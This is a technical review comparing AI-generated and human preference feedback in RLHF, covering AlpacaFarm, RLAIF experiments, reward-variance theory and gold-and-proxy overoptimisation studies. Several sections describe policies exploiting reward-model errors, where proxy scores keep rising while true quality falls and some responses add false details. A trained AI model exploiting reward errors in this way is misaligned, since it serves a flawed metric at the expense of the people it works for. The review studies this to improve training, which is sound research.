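Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. That figure includes systems such as GPT-4 that they evaluated but did not train. Without those systems it is 0.94, which corresponds to the single swap in the table, between the two supervised models. Neither learned from preference labels. The four methods that did came out in the same order in both pipelines, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This supports the simulator, but four methods is a small sample. Dubois and colleagues also did not pay for human evaluation of two methods that did badly in simulation, so the comparison could not show whether the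 simulator had wrongly rejected a good method.

The best settings carried over less well than the ranking. Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They attribute the difference to the scale of the reward model's scores. A team that develops a method in simulation therefore has to retune it for human feedback.

### Why the simulator flips labels

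If the pool prefers a response with probability *p*, flipping a quarter of the labels changes that probability to

$$p' = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

Flipping a quarter of the labels turns an 80 per cent preference into a 65 per cent one. Dubois and colleagues call this noise unbiased because the favourite stays the same, but the preference is now only half as far from an even split. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two responses' scores falls from 1.4 to 0.6. Even when the whole pool agrees, the flipped labels favour the better response only 75 per cent of the time, a gap of 1.1. Smaller gaps require a smaller KL penalty, which is consistent with the direction of the change in settings. But human labels are noisy too, so the flips alone probably don't explain a tenfold difference.

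*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how corrupted labels affect reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal, and that range includes the one-quarter rate used in AlpacaFarm. The reward models' accuracy at picking the better of two responses hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the damage.

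Dubois and colleagues flipped some of the simulated labels to reproduce over-optimisation. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as PPO ran for longer or as best-of-n chose from more responses. The pool with flipped labels produced the same pattern. With a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same answer to the same comparison, win rates kept rising and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, whereas human feedback gave the opposite ranking. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have chosen the wrong method and trained for too long.

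They suspected the cause was variability in the labels, measured as how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The figure was 35 per cent for people, 10 per cent for the GPT-4 prompt, 26 per cent for the pool and 43 per cent for the pool with flips. With only 10,000 pairs, random errors don't fully average out. The reward model learns some of them as if they were real preferences, and a policy trained for long enough can exploit those errors.

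Further tests showed that over-optimisation depended more on the flips than on the variety of judges. It occurred with the single GPT-4 prompt with flips, but not with the pool without flips. Dubois and colleagues tried several flip rates and chose 25 per cent because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. Since they tuned the simulator to produce it, the result is weak evidence that human labels cause over-optimisation for the same reason.

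Randomly flipping labels also can't imitate *bias*, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as a difference between the probability that the model prefers a response and the probability that people do. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. In AlpacaFarm, the majority of four simulated labels differed from the majority of four human labels on more than a third of pairs, though some of that disagreement is noise that four labels are too few to average out.

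Like people, the simulated judges tended to prefer longer responses. People chose the longer response 62 per cent of the time and the simulator 64 per cent. But the judges also favoured whichever response came first and responses from their own underlying model. Dubois and colleagues randomised the order and gave all methods the same training data to limit these effects, and they warn that there may be biases they did not find. They also list as limits that the instructions were simple and had no follow-up turns, that every policy started from LLaMA 7B, and that the judges relied on models much stronger than the policy. A team training a state-of-the-art model has no stronger model to use.

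### Human ratings of policies trained in the simulator

To see whether simulated feedback can also train a policy for release, Dubois and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the trained policies with Davinci003.

| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the pool, with flips | 43% |

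Human evaluators found no improvement from training PPO on the noisy pool's labels, although the simulated evaluators had reported a rise from 37 to 47 per cent. Labels from the consistent GPT-4 prompt, which had been misleading as a simulator, produced a clearly better policy. That policy scored five points below the one trained on human labels, but the difference is only about twice the standard error, so its size is uncertain. Simulated feedback may need the noise to predict the results of an experiment with people, but a team that plans to release the policy should leave it out.

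The winning policies also wrote much longer responses. The starting model's responses averaged 278 characters, and those of the best policy trained on human labels averaged 683. Some of the extra text was false. Asked who made Berlin, the policy trained on human labels described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor, and the one trained in the simulator wrote that the Romans had renamed the city "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether the training improved accuracy.

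### The same pairs with two sets of labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested whether a model could replace human labellers when training a policy for use. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF is the same procedure with AI feedback. The researchers took pairs of responses that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label them again. They trained a separate reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy from the same starting model, the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Differences between the two policies therefore came almost entirely from the source of the labels.

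People then ranked responses from the two policies and the supervised model they were both trained from. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would be if the responses were equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over supervised | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
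| RLHF over supervised | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Without a correction for length, the differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. In summarisation, length accounted for more than half of each policy's lead over the supervised model. On a third task, raters marked 88 per cent of the RLAIF policy's responses to harmful requests and similar conversations as harmless, against 76 per cent for RLHF and 64 per cent for the supervised model. A refusal can count as harmless, so these figures don't measure how useful the responses were.

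The policies did equally well, although the reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels. On human preferences held out from training, the summarisation reward model was 79.3 per cent accurate with human labels and 74.2 per cent with AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0 and 67.8 per cent. In another test, Lee and colleagues changed only the prompt they gave PaLM 2 Large. The simpler prompt led to a more accurate reward model, but people preferred the summaries from the other prompt's policy 59 per cent of the time. They concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to evaluate the result.

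Policies with equal average ratings can also differ in what they learned. Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, and that the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

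### Smaller labellers and direct scoring

Lee and colleagues also measured how often PaLM 2 models of different sizes agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. To check for position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position both times.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Chose the same position twice |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
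| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

The paper compares the 78 per cent favourably with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement among human labellers on the same dataset. But it tested the models only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which probably made the task easier.

Although the smallest model was a much worse labeller, the policy trained on its labels was nearly as good. People preferred its summaries to the supervised model's 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the policy trained with PaLM 2 Large, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues averaged the labels from both orders, which would have cancelled some of the position bias. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports a similar result with a labeller of 125 million parameters, whose feedback matched or beat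 human feedback. But GPT-4 evaluated those policies, so the result is weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

The small labeller did even better without a separate reward model. In this setup, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the labeller rated each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was a probability-weighted average of the ratings, like the one Liu, Yu and colleagues later used, rescaled to between −1 and 1. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74 per cent of the time, and to those from the policy trained with a reward model 60 per cent of the time (56 per cent after correcting for length).

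Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because a reward model loses some information when it learns to imitate the labeller, and because its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. The change in format may also have helped direct scoring, since a labeller that rates one response at a time can't favour a response because of its position. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Direct scoring requires running the labeller throughout training, while a reward model needs its labels only once. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) later built a training method on the same kind of direct score.

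### A strong critic or a weak teacher

When a strong model labels a weak model's responses, simply training the weak model to copy the strong model's own answers might produce gains as large as those from AI feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this by separating the *teacher*, which writes answers for supervised fine-tuning, from the *critic*, which labels preferences.

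Many public training sets at the time contained answers from GPT-3.5, while developers collected preferences from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this arrangement by fine-tuning several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts, then using DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the rest. For most models this raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, DPO added little or nothing to supervised fine-tuning. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

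Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible explanation with a simulation of 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher works better than learning from preferences between the policy's own responses, because those pairs contain almost nothing good to reinforce. Online training may partly overcome this limit, but they did not test it because they used a fixed set of pairs.

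The critic also evaluated the trained models. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, which makes their failure to win more convincing. But no people rated the results, so the study shows only that feedback was often unnecessary for getting high ratings from GPT-4 or Claude. Sharma and colleagues also caution against extending the finding to human feedback. People may write hurried answers but still recognise a good one, so their preferences can add information that their written answers lack.

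A result from Lee and colleagues suggests that the labeller does not always have to be stronger than the policy. For helpful dialogue, they used the same model to score responses directly and as the starting point for the policy. People preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66 per cent of the time. There was no stronger model to copy, so the improvement must have come from the model's ability to judge responses better than it usually wrote them, or from features such as length that both the model and people reward.

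### Evidence from 2026

A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. Two other 2026 studies each add part of a newer comparison.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent, so $100 buys 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones for the helpfulness task. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tested both, up to $1,000. When trained on 10,000 human examples, which cost $13,000, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on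 helpfulness, but none did on summarisation.

Their synthetic data had new responses as well as new labels, so unlike Lee and colleagues' comparison, theirs doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller. The human summarisation data dates from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries. Because supervised fine-tuning used the preferred responses, some of the advantage may come from imitating better text, as Sharma and colleagues would predict.

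The final evaluator was also a model, gpt-oss-20b. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions on each task. On summaries, it agreed with one researcher 78 per cent of the time and with the other 66 per cent, while the two researchers agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time. The sample is too small and the judgements too uncertain to show whether the evaluator favours synthetic data.

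*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did use human raters, but only to compare a policy trained on automated rewards with the model it started from. A majority of the human raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7 per cent of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7 per cent, with ties in the rest. A majority of the four judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3 per cent and the starting model in 13.3 per cent. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 85 per cent of the time with people and 83 per cent with judges. People and judges agreed closely about which policy was better, but people more often saw no difference. The human raters were not experts, and the paper presents the test as a small check.

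### How long the agreement lasts

These studies compared policies after relatively little optimisation. In AlpacaFarm, PPO did best after 40 to 80 of 390 steps, and the policies that people compared across label sources came from around steps 30 to 40. Lee and colleagues picked four high-scoring checkpoints from each run, had a language model compare their responses with the supervised model's, and looked at a dozen examples before choosing one checkpoint for human evaluation. This selection would tend to exclude checkpoints where the policy had started to worsen.

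Their results therefore show that human and simulated feedback can produce equally good policies on average, for these tasks and at well-chosen stopping points, but not that the policies would stay equally good with much longer training. Early on, a policy can improve by producing responses that both people and the labeller clearly prefer. After that, more of the remaining reward may come from features that only the labeller favours. AlpacaFarm gives reason for caution, because a decline appeared with human labels as optimisation continued, but labels from its single GPT-4 prompt gave no sign of it.

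Testing this directly would require people to rate both policies at several points in a long run. At AlpacaFarm's price of $242 for each policy evaluated, ten checkpoints from each of two runs would cost about $4,800. The ratings would be easier to interpret if researchers reported how often the raters agreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers do not report this.

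## Theory: accuracy, reward variance and the speed of learning

Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model can train a policy that people like less. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how this can happen. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders responses, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart its scores are. A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly.

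### Accuracy and reward variance

Let *g* be the true reward, the quality that the developer wants to increase. The *accuracy* of a reward model *r* on a prompt *x* is the probability that it orders a pair of responses the same way as *g*:

$$\text{acc}(r) = P_{y,y'}\Big(\text{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \text{sign}\big(g(x,y)-g(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

The result depends on where the pairs come from. Benchmarks use fixed collections of responses, whereas the reward model scores only responses that the current policy generates during training.

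*Reward variance* measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to give:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big(\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\,r(x,y')\big)^2\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big(\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big)$$

The second form is half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. Both forms average over responses sampled from the policy, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

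Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the policy gives equally often. Response 1 is truly the best and response 3 the worst.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3/3 | 0.000067 |
| Scorer B | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.16 |

Scorer A makes no mistakes but barely separates the responses. Scorer B swaps the two worse responses but puts the best one far ahead.

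### Why low variance slows training

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the time *t* that policy gradient training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount γ. Time here means the number of updates multiplied by their size. The theorem sets a minimum:

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big(\text{Var}(r)\big)\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is an average over the training prompts, measured before training starts. The factor *C* depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its weights. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold. This minimum applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used in training.

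The proof starts from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

As in GRPO, only deviations from the average score matter. Here the reason is that the probabilities of the responses sum to one, so they cannot all rise together. If all the likely responses score nearly the same, their contributions to the gradient almost cancel.

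Razin and colleagues bound the gradient by picking a threshold *c* and separating the responses that score within *c* of the average from those further away. The nearby responses contribute at most an amount proportional to *c*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the total probability of the distant ones is at most Var/*c*², which limits their contribution too. A smaller *c* tightens the first limit but loosens the second. Setting *c* to about the cube root of the variance balances them, so the gradient is at most proportional to Var^(1/3). When the variance is very low at the starting point, small changes to the weights therefore barely change the expected reward.

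A flat start would do little harm if the ground soon became steep. The proof rules this out by showing that the variance can grow only slowly:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{Var} \;\leq\; K \cdot \text{Var}^{4/3}$$

where *K* is another constant. A small variance therefore stays small for a time proportional to Var^(−1/3). Throughout that time the weights hardly move and the policy writes much the same responses as before, so their true quality can't change much either.

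In the example, B's variance is about 2,400 times A's. The cube root of 2,400 is about 13, so the minimum time under A is about 13 times longer if all else is equal. The paper also proves a tighter limit, with a power of −1/2, for *tabular* policies, which store a separate adjustable number for every response instead of computing probabilities with a network. The policy in the three-response example is tabular, so the ratio becomes about 49.

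These ratios compare minimum times, so the ratios between actual times could be larger or smaller. In this example, each response's probability initially changes in proportion to its score minus the average score. Those differences are +0.01, 0 and −0.01 under A, and +0.57, −0.33 and −0.23 under B. If the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the expected true reward initially rises 40 times faster under B.

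### What follows for choosing a reward model

Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by γ. Like scorer A, this model keeps all the scores in the right order but squeezes them into a narrow band.

A reward model can also be almost completely inaccurate and still train the policy quickly. One such model gives a score of 1 to a single good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2 per cent. If the KL penalty is small, the training time is at most proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the starting policy gives the good response. This reward model works only if the policy can already produce something good.

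The general version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, so it does not imply that accurate reward models are slow. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy still protects against over-optimisation. They also stress that the theorem describes short training runs, in which a less accurate reward model can produce better results before its errors do harm. For best-of-n selection, which ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Under best-of-n, A would beat B whenever the sample contained only responses 2 and 3.

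Theorem 3 shows that learning speed under a reward model depends on the starting policy. It describes two reward models and two groups of starting policies of equal average quality. Each reward model trains a different group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. Each gives a high score to one particular good response and the same low score to all others. If a policy almost never writes that response, its rewards have almost no variance, so it learns slowly.

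The same thing can happen with a checker that gives 1 to complete proofs and 0 to everything else. The reward variance is 0.25 for a policy that completes half its proofs and 0.001 for one that completes one in a thousand, which makes the minimum time in Theorem 1 about six times longer for the weaker policy. A scorer that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones might suit that policy, even if it misjudges more finished proofs.

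All three theorems assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients computed over every possible response, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. Theorem 1 covers ordinary language models, but Theorems 2 and 3 cover only tabular policies. In a network, the outputs could also become more sensitive to the weights during training, which could offset the effect of low reward variance, though Razin and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments.

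### Rescaling and normalising the scores

Multiplying every score by *c* multiplies the variance by *c*². If scorer A's scores were 49 times larger, they would have the same variance as B's, and with exact gradients and no KL penalty, A would train the policy slightly faster than B. In that idealised setting, scaling up the scores has the same effect as raising the learning rate. It preserves the order of the scores, and therefore accuracy, as well as the relative size of the gaps between them. With a KL penalty, it also weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

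Razin and colleagues warn that when the variance is low, sampling noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling up the rewards amplifies that noise. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change their results. This may be partly because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts each update for the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of the effect of multiplying the rewards by a constant. They suggest that it would be more promising to train reward models to leave larger margins between responses, or to sample more responses per prompt.

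GRPO centres the scores for each prompt and divides them by their standard deviation. In a group that contains each of the three responses once, A's advantages become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and B's become 1.41, −0.83 and −0.58. This removes A's disadvantage, and its perfect ranking now makes it the better of the two. Theorem 1 analyses the objective without this division, so its minimum time does not directly apply to GRPO.

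The division magnifies A's errors as well as its correct distinctions. An error of 0.03 in response 3's favor would be enough to rank it first. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation. Two widely used reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give almost identical scores to similar images made from the same prompt. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these scores magnifies trivial differences, and optimizing for those differences keeps raising the score while the images get worse.

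When a judge samples its verdicts at random, the randomness adds to the measured reward variance. If it gives the same response a 6 one time and an 8 the next, that spread doesn't help separate good responses from bad. The theory concerns the variance in average scores across responses, which a team can estimate by collecting several verdicts on each response.

### Tests with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold oracle. For the policy, they used Pythia-2.8B, an open model, after supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm data. They took about 41,400 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used four fifths to train reward models and the rest to train the policy.

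The researchers trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback's existing responses. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores shrunk to a thousandth of their size on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but left almost no signal on those prompts. For comparison, they also trained a policy on ArmoRM's unaltered scores.

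The researchers trained with RLOO, using two responses per prompt. RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. To put the reward models on one scale, the researchers divided each model's scores by the standard deviation of its scores across 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of the total that lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest is variance between prompts, which can't help the policy choose a response.

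| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

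The shrunken ArmoRM raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models. This shows that the mechanism operates in a real network, but the test is artificial because it is nearly equivalent to removing half of the training prompts. The researchers report similar results with other shrinking factors and shares of prompts.

More surprisingly, for the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the unaltered ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. Only about a quarter of the spread in ArmoRM's scores was between responses to the same prompt, compared with nearly two thirds for the reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. The accurate reward models also reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

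Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback's responses was the most accurate on those responses and the least accurate on the policy's. A developer choosing by the usual kind of benchmark would have picked it. The paper describes reward models like this as slow and prone to over-optimisation.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. The researchers then ran four variations of the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives correlations with the rise in the gold score, and its last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy on both kinds of responses.

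| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores normalised differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold oracle | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The figure of 0.83 comes from the most favourable of the five experiments. Reward variance predicted the rise in training reward well in the first four, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.98, and less well in the fifth, at 0.66. Variance alone predicted the gold score poorly in every experiment except the first. Variance and accuracy combined predicted it much better in the first four. The paper attributes the poor results in the fifth to the five trained reward models having nearly equal variance. Each correlation uses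 only a few reward models, so all of these figures are imprecise.

The experiment with different normalisation divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. This gave all the models the same average variance at the start, and therefore the same dependence on variance in Theorem 1. The original variance measure still had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise in the training reward. The theorem's limit can't explain that correlation, so the measure probably also reflects something else, such as how the variance is distributed among prompts.

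### Tests with other policies

Razin and colleagues tested whether the best reward model depends on the policy, using four public reward models and six starting policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest score of the four on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, with 90.9, followed by GRM-Gemma-2-2B with 88.4. RM-Tulu-V2-8B reached only 74.5, and RM-Gemma-2B came last with 65.4. The table shows how much each reward model raised the gold score, averaged over three runs. "SFT" marks policies that the researchers fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and "Instruct" marks Meta's instruction-tuned versions.

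| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

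The three smallest policies each did best with a different reward model, although the difference between the top two for Pythia-1B was within the variation between runs. All three larger policies did best with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the leader on RewardBench, though for the last of them the differences were too small to mean much. The best reward model did depend on the policy in these results, but a team that followed the benchmark would have lost little performance on the larger models.

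RM-Gemma-2B shows the danger of choosing a reward model by variance alone. It had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses. With Pythia-2.8B as the policy, its own score rose by 0.583 and the gold score by only 0.094.

The researchers repeated the runs on the three smaller policies with GRPO. Pythia-1B again did best with GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest reward variance of the four reward models for that policy. For Llama-3.2-1B SFT, all four finished within 0.016 of each other. If these runs also sampled two responses per prompt, as the paper's settings suggest, dividing by the standard deviation gave every pair the same two advantages, one positive and one negative, so the scores could affect the update only through which response ranked higher, not through the size of the gap.

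### Later extensions

Theorem 1 limits how fast a policy can learn when reward variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, proves that with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. It also extends the analysis to GRPO. The improvement is in the training reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover true quality when the reward model is wrong. The paper uses the result to choose training prompts.

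In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) raise the variance directly. They replace the scores in a group with new ones that have the same average and the largest possible variance, without reversing any ranking. This pushes the top scores to the maximum allowed and the bottom scores to the minimum, with at most one value in between. They report faster training than with ordinary GRPO.

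For scorer A, with limits of 0 and 1, the new scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0. GRPO's normalisation would turn these into the same advantages as the original scores, so the update would not change. The method does change the update for other groups, such as the four sky explanations, which scored 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. With limits of 0 and 2 and equal probabilities, these scores would become 0, 0, 2 and 2. The small and possibly meaningless gap between B and C would become the largest allowed, while the larger gap between C and D would disappear. Yang and colleagues also cite Razin and colleagues' experiments as evidence that low variance slows GRPO, but those experiments used the deliberately low-variance reward model only with RLOO.

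*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, looks at which ranking mistakes matter. An error usually does little harm if the policy almost never writes the response. The same is true if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because the response then tends to lose probability anyway. Scorer B's mistake is of this second kind, since it gives the two swapped responses 0.0 and 0.1, and its average score is 0.33.

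Some reward model errors can speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre response 60 per cent of the time, a poor one 35 per cent and an excellent one 5 per cent, with true rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.41. In the tabular case, the push on each response is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average, or 0.114 for the mediocre response and 0.030 for the excellent one. Training on the true reward therefore favours the mediocre response at first, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of 0, the push on that response would become negative and the push on the excellent one would rise to 0.048.

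By the same reasoning, partial credit in rule-based rewards can hold back a policy that is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. The proofs again assume exact gradients, along with a simplified policy and a single prompt. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, accuracy measures that weight mistakes by their likely harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

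## Experiments with a known target: reward models of different sizes

Razin and colleagues could measure how much their policies had really improved because they treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this kind of experiment at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers had often seen policies get worse while their reward kept rising, but human labels cost too much to measure this carefully. By using a model in place of human labelers, Gao and colleagues could vary the size of the reward model, the amount of training data and the size of the policy to see how each affected over-optimisation.

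### The gold-and-proxy design

The experiment has four steps:

1. The starting policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold oracle labels the better one in each pair.
2. The researchers train proxies of different sizes on those labels.
3. They optimise the policy against one proxy, with RL or best-of-n selection.
4. The gold oracle scores the policy's responses at many points along the way.

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold oracle. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written answers. The gold oracle labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as better, and the researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained the policy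 with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of the KL divergence, which they call *d*. They write *R* for the rise in the gold score since the start, in units of the gold scores' standard deviation. Two formulas fitted their results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

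In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The researchers fitted the coefficients separately for each method, so α values can't be compared between methods.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2β*d*, so

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For RL the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so

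$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^{*} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With best-of-*n*, the KL divergence depends only on the number of responses, *n*, and equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. A peak in *d* therefore corresponds to a specific number of responses. The table uses invented coefficients for two reward models that differ only in β.

| | α | β | Peak *d* | KL divergence | *n* at the peak | Gain in gold score |
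|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward model | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| Larger reward model | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |

The larger reward model's maximum gain is 25 per cent higher, but reaching it takes nearly ten times as many responses. Sampling more responses than the optimum does little harm in this example. A team that used the smaller reward model to pick the best of 1,400 responses would still gain 0.94. The gain would fall to zero only at *d* = 4, which takes 24 million responses.

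RL is more sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponent. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 7.4 with a gain of 1.48. Cutting β by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to 10.3 and raises the gain to 1.86.

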